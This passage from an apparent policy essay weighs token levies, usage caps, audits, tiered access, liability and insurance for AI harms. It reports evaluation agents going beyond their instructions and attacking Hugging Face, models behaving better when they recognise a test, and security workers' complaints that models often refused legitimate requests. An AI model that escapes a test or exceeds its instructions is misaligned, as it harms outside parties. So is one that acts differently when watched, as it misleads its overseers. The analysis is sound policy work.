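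### Ceilings on a single task

A usage cap suits a power grid that fails above some load, and a cap on tokens per task might suit a model that becomes dangerous above some number of tokens. If companies had stopped every task at 10 million tokens, no model in AISI's tests would have completed the 20-hour attack.

But the ceiling would have to keep falling as models improved. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the fastest run against Zero Energy cost about $50, or roughly 22 million tokens at the median run's cost per token. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation of the model's hacking ability, found that Astra's successful runs would cost substantially less than Sol's if both models were priced the same per token.

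A limit that low would stop a lot of legitimate work. AISI estimates that an agent needs millions of tokens to do what takes a skilled person an hour, and billions to do a week's work. A limit of 20 million tokens could therefore cut off an agent partway through an ordinary day's programming, or while it was looking for the same weaknesses to repair them.

An attacker could also stay under the ceiling by splitting the work into separate tasks. In its tests, AISI used a tool that condensed the record of earlier steps so that a model could keep going beyond its normal memory. A user could do something similar by saving a summary when one task reached the ceiling and pasting it into the next. The company would have to recognise the two tasks as one project, perhaps across several accounts. The ceiling also works only where a company controls how the model is run. Crosley reports in *Cybersecurity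 Is Proof of Work* that by July 2026 an open-weight model, which anyone can download, had finished the 20-hour attack once in ten attempts.

Aguirre's proposed ceiling on computing speed wouldn't help here. At a trillion FLOP per token, 100 million tokens take 10^20 FLOP, which his limit would allow in one second.

A more promising ceiling would be the largest number of tokens per task that the developer has tested. A developer that had tested a model with at most 10 million tokens per task could not offer customers more until it had tested the model with more. Users could still get around the ceiling by dividing their work into smaller tasks, but the developer would have a commercial reason to test its models with as many tokens as customers want to use.

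### Scrutiny triggered by volume

A company could have a person review a long run instead of stopping it. Human review costs about the same for a short run as for a long one, so it makes most sense for long runs. If a specialist charges $50 to check a job, checking one of 100 million tokens adds 50 cents per million tokens, which is what Cuban's levy would collect at its upper limit. Checking a chat of 1,000 tokens would also cost $50, or $50,000 per million tokens.

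But most heavy users are innocent. At $4 per million tokens, a customer that spends $100,000 a year uses about 68 million tokens a day, nearly as many as GPT-6.2 Astra used in its median run against Zero Energy. Anthropic has more than 11,900 customers that spend at least that much. If a rule flagged everyone above 60 million tokens a day, it would flag roughly 12,000 of Anthropic's customers every day. Even if 12 of them were attackers, 99.9% of those flagged would be doing nothing wrong, and checking them all at $50 each would cost $600,000 a day.

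A company could narrow down which accounts to review by flagging unusual volume, such as a new account that runs 70 million tokens on its first day, and having a program check what the tokens are for before a person reviews them. Attackers could respond by spreading their work across accounts or breaking into an established customer's account, though that would take more effort than paying a levy.

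The check also has to happen quickly. The fastest run against Zero Energy took 5 hours and 18 minutes, so a monthly report to a regulator would arrive too late to stop a similar attack, though it could help investigators afterwards. A volume trigger looks almost useless for biology, because the heaviest user in the trial averaged only about 36,000 tokens per four-hour session. A company would have to look at the content of the questions instead.

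### Paying for oversight

A tax can raise money even if it deters nobody. Faivre and Cen list funding oversight as one of three reasons to tax AI, because governments struggle to compete with companies for technical staff and much of their testing capacity is underfunded. They see taxation as a supplement to other rules, not a replacement.

The rate could be very low. A charge of one cent per million tokens on Google's mid-2025 volume alone would raise about $58 million a year. At that rate, the charge for an attempt that used 100 million tokens would be $1. The software firm from the earlier example would owe less than a dollar a month, so ordinary customers would have no reason to cut back.

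Little of the money would go to computing. Twelve runs at the median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra come to about $2,000, whereas AISI spent five months building Zero Energy. The spending seems worthwhile because without such tests the public would know much less about what these models can do. But testing prevents harm only if somebody can act on the results, for example by delaying a release.

The government could raise this money through an annual fee, without counting tokens. A fee of $6 million from each of ten developers would raise slightly more than the one-cent levy would from Google. It would also give the overseer a steadier budget, because a levy would bring in less whenever people ran the models less, including when the overseer's own warnings persuaded them to. The levy's advantage is that its revenue would grow automatically with use.

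In the United States, a tax may also be easier to pass. Faivre and Cen note that Congress can approve major tax bills by a simple majority, while many other laws in practice need 60 votes in the Senate. But Senate rules largely limit those bills to taxes and spending, so Congress might be able to fund inspectors this way and still need a separate law to require AI companies to let them in.

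## Measuring use, and the use that goes unmeasured

A tax on tokens depends on counts that the taxed companies produce, and outsiders have no reliable way to check them. A law that let inspectors into AI companies would also help collect the tax. Some use is missing from the counts because nobody sells it.

### From the server to the tax return

A model produces tokens on a server owned by the AI company or a cloud company. The AI company's software counts each customer's tokens and sends a bill. Under the plan by Irwin and colleagues, the company would add a percentage to each bill and pay that amount to the government.

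The customer sees the text and the number of tokens billed, but not how the model split the text into tokens, and the same text can be split in several ways. Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?*, give the example of a model that writes "Damascus" as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus", while the provider reports four, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus", and so charges twice as much for the same word.

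In English, a provider that reported every character as a token could bill for about four times the true count. Customers might notice that, so the researchers tried a subtler method, which reports only ways of splitting the text into tokens that the model could plausibly have produced. It raised the count by up to 11.2% on a small open model, but by only 1.8% or 0.28% when stricter settings ruled out more unlikely tokens. These simulations are not evidence that any company overcharges.

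A company gains by overstating the count to its customers and by understating it to the government. Suppose an honest bill is $1,000 and the levy adds 10%. If the company overstates the count by a tenth, the customer pays $1,100 plus a $110 levy. The company can then report the true count to the government, pay the $100 levy, and keep the other $10 as well as the $100 overcharge.

A government could make this harder by comparing the company's return with its customers' invoices, as tax offices do with value-added tax. But the comparison works best for business customers, who keep invoices to claim refunds. Irwin and colleagues would tax only final consumption, and few consumers send their receipts to the tax office.

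Once a model has produced an answer, the number of tokens is definite and the company's servers can record it. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, who runs the think tank American Action Forum, therefore goes too far when he doubts that a token tax has a usable base. He asked Bloomberg Government how anyone can identify one token when digital things can divide and rearrange endlessly. Getting an honest copy of the company's record is harder than counting the tokens.

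### Checking the count from outside

Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2025), in *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models*, describe a test for an outside auditor. The auditor sends the model a prompt and receives the answer and the tokens that the company says it used. From the model's own probabilities, the auditor estimates how many tokens the model would use on average to write exactly that text. Any excess feeds into a score that starts at 1:

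new score = old score × (1 + λ × excess tokens)

Here λ determines how much weight each answer gets. If the company is honest, the excess averages zero and the score has no tendency to rise. The auditor accuses the company once the score passes 20, a threshold that keeps the chance of a false accusation below 5%. For one model the researchers set λ at 0.07. The score would then pass 20 on the 16th answer if the company added three tokens to every answer, and on the 45th if it added one.

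In the simulations, where the excess varied between answers, the audit caught dishonest providers within about 70 answers. It accused no honest provider in 150 trials on each of three models. An auditor can also run the test on old bills, so a company that starts billing honestly when the audit begins can still be caught.

The test is more useful to a customer than to a tax office, because it looks for counts that are too high. If a company reports too few tokens, the excess is negative and the score falls towards zero. An auditor could probably reverse the sign to detect undercounting, but a company can more easily reduce its tax by leaving answers out. If it reports 8 million of its 10 million answers, each with the correct count, it evades a fifth of the tax and passes the test.

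To catch this, the tax office could send requests from ordinary-looking accounts and later look for them in the company's tax records. If the company had left out a fifth of all requests at random, the chance of finding all 20 planted requests would be 0.8^20, or about 1%.

The auditor also needs the model's probabilities, which developers of closed models usually keep secret. The researchers point out that the EU AI Act lets authorities demand the source code of high-risk systems when other checks have failed. A tax office would need a similar power. The researchers tested their method only on small open models with simulated providers, so nobody knows how well it would work on a real company.

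Hidden reasoning is even harder to measure because the auditor doesn't see the text. Irwin and colleagues want researchers to find ways to estimate the number of hidden tokens from the question and the answer. But a model may reason for very different lengths of time about the same question, so such an estimate might justify an investigation but would hardly be accurate enough to calculate a tax.

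Charging by the character would remove one of these problems. Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that, among prices that add up token by token, only those based on characters give the provider no reason to misreport how the text was split into tokens. Anyone with a copy of the text could check a levy on characters. But a Chinese character usually carries more meaning than an English letter, so languages would need separate rates. The levy would also follow electricity use less closely than one on tokens.

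### Standard rates and inspection

Irwin and colleagues propose that the cloud company check the count in up to three stages. It would first compare the AI company's figure with its own logs, without looking inside the model. If that failed, it would apply a standard rate based on the average number of tokens in a run of that kind of model. If that failed too, the AI company would have to show auditors how the model had produced its output.

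The idea of a standard rate comes from Norway's oil taxes. Norway taxes crude oil at an official price, so an oil company can't cut its tax by selling cheaply to its own affiliate. But Norway still measures how much oil the company sells. With AI, the number of tokens is itself in doubt, and one request can use thousands of times as many as another.

Suppose the standard is 2,000 tokens per request, and a company sells agents that use 200,000. If it can make the first check fail, it pays for only 1% of its tokens. Irwin and colleagues also suggest applying the standard only when a reported count looks too low, but this company could report 2,000 and look normal. Separate standards for chats and agents would help, though officials would have to tell the two apart and keep both standards up to date. They would also have to confirm which model had run, since a company might claim to have used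 one with a lower rate.

Inspection inside the company is the last resort in this plan, because companies want to protect their trade secrets. But Irwin and colleagues admit that the first two stages are unsolved problems, so for now every audit would need an inside inspection. This undercuts their claim that governments can enforce a token tax, which is one of the main advantages they give for it.

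Hardware may eventually make inspection less intrusive. A secure enclave is a protected part of a chip that encrypts the work inside it. According to *Double Blind Evals* (2026), a customer can use one to confirm that a cloud company ran the right program, without revealing the data to that company. To cheat, the cloud company and the chipmaker would have to collude. This is reassuring if they are separate firms, but Google could cheat without another firm's help because it designs AI chips, runs the data centres that use them and develops the models.

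*TensorCommitments* (2026) proposes a cryptographic record of the calculations behind each answer, with a claimed overhead of about 0.1% for the checker and less than 1% for the provider. This would help customers who wanted proof that the work they were billed for was done, but it would be less useful to a tax office, because proof that one run happened doesn't show that there were no others.

### What a cloud company can see

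The plan to use cloud companies as auditors builds on *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), which compares these companies to banks that have to check their customers' identities and report suspicious payments. Cloud companies could keep records of who uses large amounts of computing power, check some of what those customers tell regulators, and cut off the ones that break the rules.

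Cloud providers already record which chips a customer rents, for how many hours, and how much power the machines draw. They don't normally see the customer's code or data, and token counts aren't among the records that Heim and colleagues list. The proposal by Irwin and colleagues would therefore require providers to collect new data.

Chip-hours give only an upper limit on tokens. Suppose an AI company rents enough chips to produce 10 trillion tokens a month and reports 4 trillion. It may have kept the chips 40% busy, or it may have produced 6 trillion tokens and hidden a third of them. Some cloud companies also measure how busy each chip is, which would narrow the range, but the number of tokens a busy chip produces still depends on the model. This check could catch a company that hid most of its use, though probably not one that hid a tenth.

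The cloud company may not want to catch violators. Heim and colleagues warn that a cloud company and an AI developer have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports when they are the same firm or close partners. They suggest extra outside scrutiny, protection for whistleblowers and perhaps limits on the partnerships. Irwin and colleagues say that a combined firm should face the same requirements, but it would then be auditing itself.

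How much the levy intrudes on privacy depends on what data it requires. A monthly total for each AI company reveals almost nothing about the people who use its models. But Irwin and colleagues want different rates for different languages, an exemption for businesses, and a tax that goes to the country where the customer is. Somebody would therefore have to record language, business status and location for each customer or request.

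Heim and colleagues thought the privacy problem was manageable, partly because they were considering a few large companies that develop or deploy frontier models, and privacy law protects companies less than it protects people. They also rejected giving cloud companies direct access to customers' code and data. The problem is greater when the records concern individual users. Ansari notes that monitoring each query affects users' privacy in a way that monitoring a training run does not.

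### Models that people run themselves

When a firm runs an open-weight model itself, there is no seller to tax and no bill to check. A levy on sales encourages this. If a firm could do the same work with an open model for 5% more than it now pays for tokens, it would switch to avoid a 10% levy. Any harm would continue, perhaps with weaker safeguards.

If the firm rents chips from a cloud company, that company's records show roughly how much computing the firm uses, but they don't cover chips the firm owns. Irwin and colleagues suggest an international register of advanced chips, which would show who could be running a large model but not how much they ran it. A yearly charge on each registered chip would resemble the product tax on cars, since the owner would pay the same however much the chip was used.

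The chips could record their own use. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a processor that would issue "receipts" for what data an AI chip had processed and how. If the device could turn these into a simple statement, such as a number of tokens, the tax office would learn only that. Otherwise, somebody would have to read the receipts, which is less private. It is also still unclear how to stop an owner from hiding extra computation, for example by disguising it as training data. A rule requiring such devices in new chips would not cover the chips that companies already own.

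The gap may not be worth closing for small users. A person who runs a model on a laptop adds little to the strain on the grid and already pays for the electricity.

### Computation moved abroad

A levy based on the customer's location doesn't change when the seller moves its servers. But a company with offices in Texas and Toronto could have the Toronto office buy the tokens and share the results with the Texas office. Countries with a value-added tax often make business customers declare the tax on imported services themselves. This relies on the customer's honesty, though a government can audit a firm at home more easily than one abroad.

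For sales to consumers, the government has to persuade the foreign seller to register. Large companies usually register because they want to keep access to the market. A small overseas service that resells an open model has less to lose by not registering.

Cloud companies can help only where the law requires them to. Heim and colleagues say their scheme's success depends on many countries adopting it, because AI work could otherwise move to places with less oversight. Ansari finds that commercial technology already exists for 15 of 20 ways of governing how models run, but that none is adequate against a capable government that runs the model itself. He also finds that the technology is ready only where the company running the model cooperates, which a company evading tax would not do.

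### A developer's own agents

AI companies are among the heaviest users of their own models, and they don't bill themselves for that use. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that about 30,000 agents were running at once on its main internal platform. If each agent used about 4.7 million tokens an hour, the rate of GPT-6.2 Astra's median run against AISI's Zero Energy network, together they would use roughly 100 trillion tokens a month. A charge of 50 cents per million tokens would then come to about $50 million a month. The true figure could be much lower, because an agent may spend much of its time waiting for other programs.

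This gap is serious if the levy is for strain on the grid, because a data centre uses as much electricity for an internal token as for one that is sold. Heim and colleagues argue that a company shouldn't escape oversight by calling its computing internal. A tax could apply the same principle by charging for the tokens a company processes instead of the tokens it sells. A fixed charge per token would be simpler here than a percentage, since a developer may be using an unreleased model with no market price.

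Internal use can also harm outsiders directly. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in an internal evaluation of hacking ability attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack. A levy on sales would not have applied to this use, because it involved no sale.

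A levy on all tokens would have counted the agents' work but probably wouldn't have prevented the attack. If each of the 1,200 agents had used 73 million tokens, as in the median run against Zero Energy, a charge of 50 cents per million would have come to about $44,000. A company of OpenAI's size would hardly cancel an evaluation to save that. OpenAI would also have owed the same amount if the agents had used as many tokens without leaving the test, so the levy would have given it no reason to isolate them better.

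It would also tax safety testing, and governments should want developers to test with more tokens. Design rules can address the isolation directly. The state laws already require large developers to plan for risks from their internal use of models. The EU AI Act also covers internal use, with narrow exceptions, though Ansari notes that nobody has worked out in much detail how the Act's duties apply while a model used internally is running.

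### Charging for computing or electricity instead

A levy on data-centre computing or electricity doesn't depend on a sale, so it closes some of these gaps. It also covers things that a levy on AI sales leaves out, as the table shows.

| Use | Levy on sales, by customer's location | Levy on data-centre computing | Levy on data-centre electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open model on rented chips at home | Missed | Covered | Covered |
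| Open model on a firm's own small servers | Missed | Missed unless the chips report | Missed if the site is below the size limit |
| Home customer, foreign data centre | Covered if the seller or customer declares it | Missed | Missed |
| Foreign customer, home data centre | Not charged | Covered | Covered |
| Developer's own agents | Missed | Covered | Covered |
| Training a model | Not charged | Covered unless exempt | Covered |
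| Video and email | Not charged | Depends on which chips count | Covered |

Salinas's proposed tax begins at 1 megawatt, which could exclude firms that host their own models. A server with eight H100 chips draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so a firm could run nearly 100 of them, before counting cooling, and stay below that threshold.

Neither levy covers work that a company does abroad, and Faivre and Cen warn that a tax on electricity or water could lead companies to look for the place with the lowest rate. A government could charge for the electricity behind imported AI services, but it would need to know how many tokens customers had imported and how much energy each had used, which brings back the counting problem.

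Whether the additional coverage is a mistake depends on which harm the levy is meant to address. A kilowatt-hour strains the grid equally whether it is used to train a model, answer a question or stream a film, so a levy for grid strain should cover all three. A levy for harm from AI's output should not cover streaming video or a chemist's simulation run on the same chips.

A government that wanted to tax only inference, the running of models, would have to distinguish it from training. Heim and colleagues thought cloud companies could probably tell large early training runs from inference. The distinction is harder to make in reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model makes many attempts at a task and the developer's software adjusts the model to favor whatever worked. The attempts are mostly inference, so a company could plausibly describe the same work as either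 training or inference.

A levy on computing also needs a measure of work done. If officials multiplied chip-hours by the chip's top speed, the levy would in effect charge for reserved computing capacity whether or not the company used it, and the company would have no reason to do less computing on the chips it had.

Electricity meters avoid this, but a data centre with its own gas turbines can generate power that doesn't pass through a utility's meter, so the law would have to require a meter there as well.

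### What design rules have to measure

A design rule needs far fewer measurements than a token levy, because a developer can test a model before release and after important changes, but each measurement is harder. Faivre and Cen describe the auditing and evaluation tools that many AI rules depend on as nascent. AISI's test and OpenAI's own test ranked Astra and Sol in opposite orders for misbehaviour, though both testers may have been completely honest. Under a token levy, the company at least knows the correct count, even if it doesn't report it to the tax office.

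Secrecy complicates testing too. A developer doesn't want outsiders to copy its model's weights, and a tester doesn't want the developer to see the questions, because the developer could train the model on them. *Double Blind Evals* proposes using secure enclaves to protect both the weights and the questions. An enclave could confirm that a particular model took a particular test and got a particular score, but not that the test measured the right danger.

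The errors also have different consequences. If a company understates its tokens by 5%, the government loses about 5% of the tax, whereas a poor test could let a developer release a model that helps somebody make a weapon.

Faivre and Cen see an advantage in taxes because companies already file returns and governments already audit them. This is true of taxes on revenue and electricity, which accounts and meters already record, but much less true of taxes on tokens. A levy that charged less for safer models would need an honest count of usage as well as safety tests.

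## Using design rules and usage charges together

A government that combines usage charges with design rules must both count tokens and test models. Adding the second instrument is worthwhile only if it prevents enough of the harm that remains under the first to justify the extra measurement.

Suppose customers use 100 million tokens a month, every million tokens does $2 of harm to others, and each 10-cent increase in the price per million reduces usage by 1 million tokens. A safeguard that costs 50 cents per million tokens would halve the harm to $1. In the table, "value lost" is what the forgone usage was worth to customers above its original price.

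| Policy | Tokens run | Harm to others | Cost of safeguard | Value lost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 million | $200 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| $2 levy, no safeguard | 80 million | $160 | $0 | $20 | $20 |
| Safeguard required | 95 million | $95 | $47.50 | $1.25 | $56.25 |
| Safeguard required, $1 levy | 85 million | $85 | $42.50 | $11.25 | $61.25 |
| Safeguard required, $2 levy | 75 million | $75 | $37.50 | $31.25 | $56.25 |

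Once the government requires the safeguard, a $1 levy makes customers cancel the runs worth less than the remaining harm, which adds $5 a month to the net benefit. If the government kept the levy at $2, customers would also cancel runs worth more than their harm, and the extra $5 would disappear.

A levy adds more benefit when the safeguard prevents less harm. If the safeguard left $1.50 of harm per million tokens, the right levy would add $11.25 of benefit a month. If it left 50 cents, the levy would add only $1.25, which might not cover the cost of counting tokens.

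### Combining taxes on cars

Fullerton and West simulated combinations like these for 1,261 American drivers. In their model, each driver divides a budget between driving, a bigger engine, a newer car and everything else. A car's pollution is the number of miles driven multiplied by its emissions per mile, which depend on its engine size and age. They estimated how emissions vary with size and age from tests of 342 Californian cars, and inferred each driver's tastes from their 1994 purchases. They then used a computer to search for the tax rates that left people best off, with each driver getting the tax back as a lump sum.

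The ideal policy is a tax on each car's emissions. The other policies use the same rates for everybody.

| Policy | Share of the ideal gain | Cut in emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Tax on emissions | 100% | 42.7% |
| Petrol, engine size and newness | 71% | 32.1% |
| Petrol and newness | 71% | 32.1% |
| Petrol and engine size | 62% | 28.8% |
| Petrol only | 62% | 28.8% |
| Engine size and newness | 20% | 9.8% |
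| Newness only | 20% | 9.7% |
| Engine size only | 0.3% | 0.1% |

The best rate on newness is a subsidy of about $80 a quarter for a brand-new car and less than $3 for a 14-year-old one. The best rate on engine size is also a subsidy, though a tiny one, because a big engine burns more petrol, which discourages driving.

The petrol tax and the newness subsidy have partly overlapping effects. The tax alone achieves 62% of the ideal gain and the subsidy alone achieves 20%, but together they achieve 71%, less than the sum of 82%. When the government uses both, the petrol tax drops from 29 cents a gallon to 27, and the subsidy falls by more than a quarter.

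A government that uses more instruments also has more rates it could set wrongly. When Fullerton and West set all three rates as if everybody were the average driver, the combination produced 61.5% of the ideal gain, slightly less than the best petrol tax alone.

The 71% is probably too high for real cars, because Knittel and Sandler found wide differences between similar ones. Within the model, the result ranged only from 68% to 73% as the economists varied how readily people switch between driving and other spending.

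The newness subsidy depends on design rules. Newer cars in the data were cleaner largely because the law required manufacturers to make them cleaner, so the subsidy moved people into cars that met stricter standards.

Some equipment may be easier to require than to subsidise. Fullerton and West (1999), in *Can Taxes on Cars and on Gasoline Mimic an Unavailable Tax*, note that if drivers gain nothing from pollution-control equipment, a subsidy has to cover its whole cost, and even then drivers have no reason to prefer having it. Customers may be similarly indifferent to an AI safeguard that protects only other people.

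### A levy that depends on tested safety

A petrol tax whose rate depended on the car being filled could match the ideal emissions tax, but drivers might then siphon petrol from a clean car into a dirty one. A token levy that varied with the model's safety would have similar advantages and problems.

No government appears to have a usage charge that varies with a model's design. Irwin and colleagues would set a separate rate for each family of models, but only because models split text into tokens differently. Faivre and Cen mention exemptions based on benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI models, as one option.

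A tester could set a rating by giving the model many tasks like those customers give it, with its usual safeguards on, and counting the harmful incidents. Suppose each task takes 1 million tokens and an average incident costs other people $500. A model that causes 2 incidents in 1,000 tasks then does $1 of harm per million tokens, and a model that causes 4 does $2.

A short test could easily rank these two models wrongly. If the tester ran 1,000 tasks on each, the safer model would score no better than the other about 27% of the time. Running 10,000 tasks on each would reduce that to less than 1%. At $4 per million tokens, 10,000 tasks would cost $40,000, which a large developer could easily afford.

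But no affordable test of this kind could measure the rate of a disaster that happens once in a billion tasks. A rated levy therefore suits frequent, modest harms. For severe harms, the government would still need a minimum standard that developers can't pay to avoid.

A developer that sold 100 trillion tokens a month would save $100 million a month by moving from the $2 rate to the $1 rate, so it would have a strong reason to game the test. It could train the model on the test questions, or submit a cautious version and loosen the safeguards afterwards. The model might also behave better because it recognised the test, even if nobody at the company intended it to. Volkswagen deliberately built similar behaviour into its diesel cars, admitting in 2015 that their software detected emissions tests and ran the full pollution controls only during them.

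Testers could make cheating harder by keeping their questions secret and retesting the model through ordinary customer accounts. If the model did worse on the retest, the developer could owe the difference in the charge for every token it had sold since the first test. Testers would also have to confirm which model customers were getting, which Irwin and colleagues discuss as the "model substitution problem".

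The schedule of rates matters too. If developers paid $1 for models with up to 3 incidents per 1,000 tasks and $2 for all others, they would work hard to get from 3.1 to 3 but have no tax reason to go further. Faivre and Cen warn that companies may try to stay just below such a cut-off. A rate that rose steadily with the number of incidents would avoid this.

### Tiered access

A developer can apply strict safeguards to the public and looser ones to people it has vetted, instead of charging the two groups different rates. OpenAI does this for computer security, where someone fixing a vulnerability may need the same information as someone exploiting it.

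OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced the programme in February, alongside stronger basic safeguards for all users. In April, OpenAI added tiers that gave users stronger features if they completed more verification, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). In August it divided the programme, by then named Daybreak, into Blue and Red tiers. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many security workers had been complaining that the leading companies' models often refused their requests.

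By late November, OpenAI described the tiers roughly as follows.

| Tier | Who can use it | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Any customer | Usual safeguards and no specialised security models |
| Blue | Approved individuals, organisations and governments | Fewer refusals on some models, such as GPT-6 Sol, but usual safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Red | Approved organisations | Fewer refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra, and access to GPT-5.6 Cyber |

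A still stronger model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires separate approval. Buying more from OpenAI doesn't guarantee approval for any tier, and approved customers may not resell their access or build it into products for their own customers. Individuals who apply for Blue must also prove their identity, have a paid plan and use a physical security key. The key makes it harder for an attacker to take over an approved account.

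Blue barely changes how often GPT-5.6 Sol answers the most sensitive requests. it-daily's *Access Restricted to Vetted Partners* reports a test that included requests for help getting past login checks. Sol answered 1.5% of the requests with its standard safeguards and about 2% with Blue, while the specialised GPT-5.5-Cyber answered 57.3%.

Whether tiers do more good than harm depends on how well the company checks people. Suppose 1,000 defenders and 10 attackers ask for the same help, which is worth $100 to each defender and lets each attacker do $50,000 of damage. Helping everybody produces $100,000 of value and $500,000 of damage. If the company approves 900 defenders and lets one attacker through by mistake, the value is $90,000 and the damage is $50,000. A second attacker would raise the damage to $100,000, which is more than the value.

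A company can reduce that risk by approving fewer customers. In April, according to Axios, Anthropic was giving only about 40 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview. This meant attackers had fewer accounts to steal, but most defenders couldn't use the model.

Daybreak varies the safeguards but doesn't set quotas. OpenAI's token limits still depend mainly on payment. A developer could vary both safeguards and quotas, giving unverified customers a small quota for security work and verified customers a large one. AISI's tests suggest that this would lower an unverified attacker's chance of success, at least until the attacker opened more accounts.

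Checking the customer also doesn't stop a model from going beyond its instructions, as GPT-6 Astra did in AISI's simulation. The developer's basic duties therefore have to apply at every tier, even when the customer is honest and verified.

### Liability and insurance

A levy and a safety rating both depend on an estimate of future harm. Liability makes a company pay for harm that has already happened. Strict liability gives the company a reason both to take care and to limit use, as it does for drivers.

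*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) identifies four factors that determine whether liability or regulation works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether anybody would sue, and how much each system costs to run.

Liability works well when companies know more than officials do, since each company can choose its own precautions. AI developers usually know their own models best, but a government may know more about how terrorists try to obtain weapons.

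A developer's ability to pay matters most for very large harms. Suppose a developer with $1 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $10 billion of damage. A safeguard that costs $2 million a year would halve that chance, preventing $5 million of expected damage a year, so it is well worth buying. But the developer can't lose more than its $1 billion, so the safeguard saves it only $500,000 a year. The developer has no financial reason to buy the safeguard, and only a rule would make it do so.

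Liability also fails if victims can't find anyone to sue. LawAI's *Mapping AI Policy* gives the examples of foreign adversaries, anonymous attackers and harms for which no one person is responsible. Fraud victims rarely learn which model wrote a scam email. If only one in 20 could trace the email to a model, the developer would pay for 5% of the damage. Courts could award 20 times the damage to compensate, but then more companies would be unable to pay.

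Courts may also struggle to decide who should pay. LawAI describes a patient who follows false medical advice from a chatbot. The developer, the company that offered the chatbot, the platform that spread the advice and the patient could each have prevented the harm, and people will disagree about who could have prevented it most cheaply.

Inspectors have to be paid every year, while courts get involved only after something goes wrong. But nobody will hire a lawyer over a $27 rise in an electricity bill, and when many people each lose a little, a levy is cheaper than thousands of lawsuits.

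*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) concludes that using liability and regulation together is generally better than relying on either alone. Regulation is imperfect because regulators don't know exactly how risky each company is, and liability is imperfect because some companies escape lawsuits or can't pay. A rule would force the $1 billion developer to buy the safeguard, while liability would give a richer developer with a more dangerous model a reason to do more than the rule requires.

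A government could also require developers to buy liability insurance. The developer with $1 billion might then have another $4 billion of cover, so victims could recover up to $5 billion. With its own money at risk, an insurer would have good reason to test models honestly and charge more for dangerous ones.

An insurance premium would have to rise with the number of tokens run to affect how much a model is used. Insurance can also make a developer less careful if the insurer can't see the developer's precautions. No insurer could cover the worst pandemic that a model might help someone start, so insurance can't replace safety rules for harms that large.

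### How instruments can clash

A levy may not change use if a binding cap already limits it. Suppose the customers in the opening example have no safeguard, and the government caps their use at 80 million tokens with tradable allowances. An allowance for a million tokens will sell for $2, because customers value the last million at $2 more than its price. If the government adds a levy of $1 per million tokens, customers still use 80 million tokens and the price of an allowance falls to $1. The government collects $80 in tax, and allowance holders lose the same amount.

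The levy would reduce use if demand fell. If the last million tokens under the cap were worth only 50 cents more than their price, a $1 levy would cut use to 75 million tokens. Bornstein and Bedi discuss taxes as alternatives to their allowances, but a low tax could also serve as a backstop in case a government issued too many allowances.

Europe already caps carbon dioxide from power stations. If a levy led a European data centre to use less electricity, its power station could sell the spare emission allowances to a steelworks, which could then emit more. The EU cancels some surplus allowances, so total emissions might still fall a little. Faivre and Cen suggest taxing only the environmental costs that existing taxes don't cover.

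A levy and liability can also both charge for the same harm. A developer that pays a levy of $1 per million tokens and expects to pay another $1 in damages faces twice the right charge. The last row of the opening table shows this case, in which the levy's benefit disappears. The government could avoid this by letting developers deduct damages from the levy. Protecting developers from lawsuits whenever they follow a safety rule is the opposite mistake, because they then pay nothing for the harm the rule doesn't prevent.

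Design rules burden small developers most because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. If an audit costs $1 million a year, it adds 10 cents per million tokens for a developer that sells 10 trillion tokens a year. For one that sells 100 billion, it adds $10 per million, which could easily exceed the price of the tokens. Faivre and Cen argue that taxes are easier on small firms than special AI rules, which would require them to hire consultants or build a new team.

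Governments can exempt small developers, but LawAI warns that if new companies can easily enter a market, rules for the established ones may just move business to less scrupulous competitors. An exemption also makes little sense for severe harms, since a small company's model could still help someone make a weapon. A levy could help by paying for public tests that small developers use free of charge.

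### Which instrument suits which harm

LawAI expects legislators to need many separate bills because AI's harms differ so much. For each kind of harm, the table lists the instrument with the strongest case and the conditions it would need to work.

| Harm | Best-suited instrument | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Strain on the power grid | Electricity charge, with a limit at peak hours | Meters record all the power a data centre uses, hour by hour |
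| Carbon emissions | Electricity charge that follows the local grid's emissions | No binding cap already covers those emissions |
| Water shortages | Local water charge that rises with scarcity | Meters record all the water a data centre takes |
| Damage by customers' agents | Levy with a discount for safer set-ups, plus liability | Testers can rank the set-ups, and victims can trace the agent |
| Weapons that could kill many people | Design duties before release, whatever the developer's size | Tests can reveal the danger in time |
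| Major cyberattacks | Design duties, plus tiered access | Identity checks stop nearly all attackers, and nobody steals the weights |
| Fraud and deliberate falsehoods | Safeguards and account checks, plus penalties for the person responsible | The developer controls how people run the model and can recognise misuse |
| Discrimination and loss of privacy | Rules for particular uses, plus liability | Victims can find out how the system treated them or their data |
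| Dependence on chatbots | Rules on how chatbots behave, with time limits for children | Trials show that the behaviour or the hours cause harm |
| Lost tax revenue from wages | Broad tax on final use of AI | AI reduces the taxes that governments collect from work |
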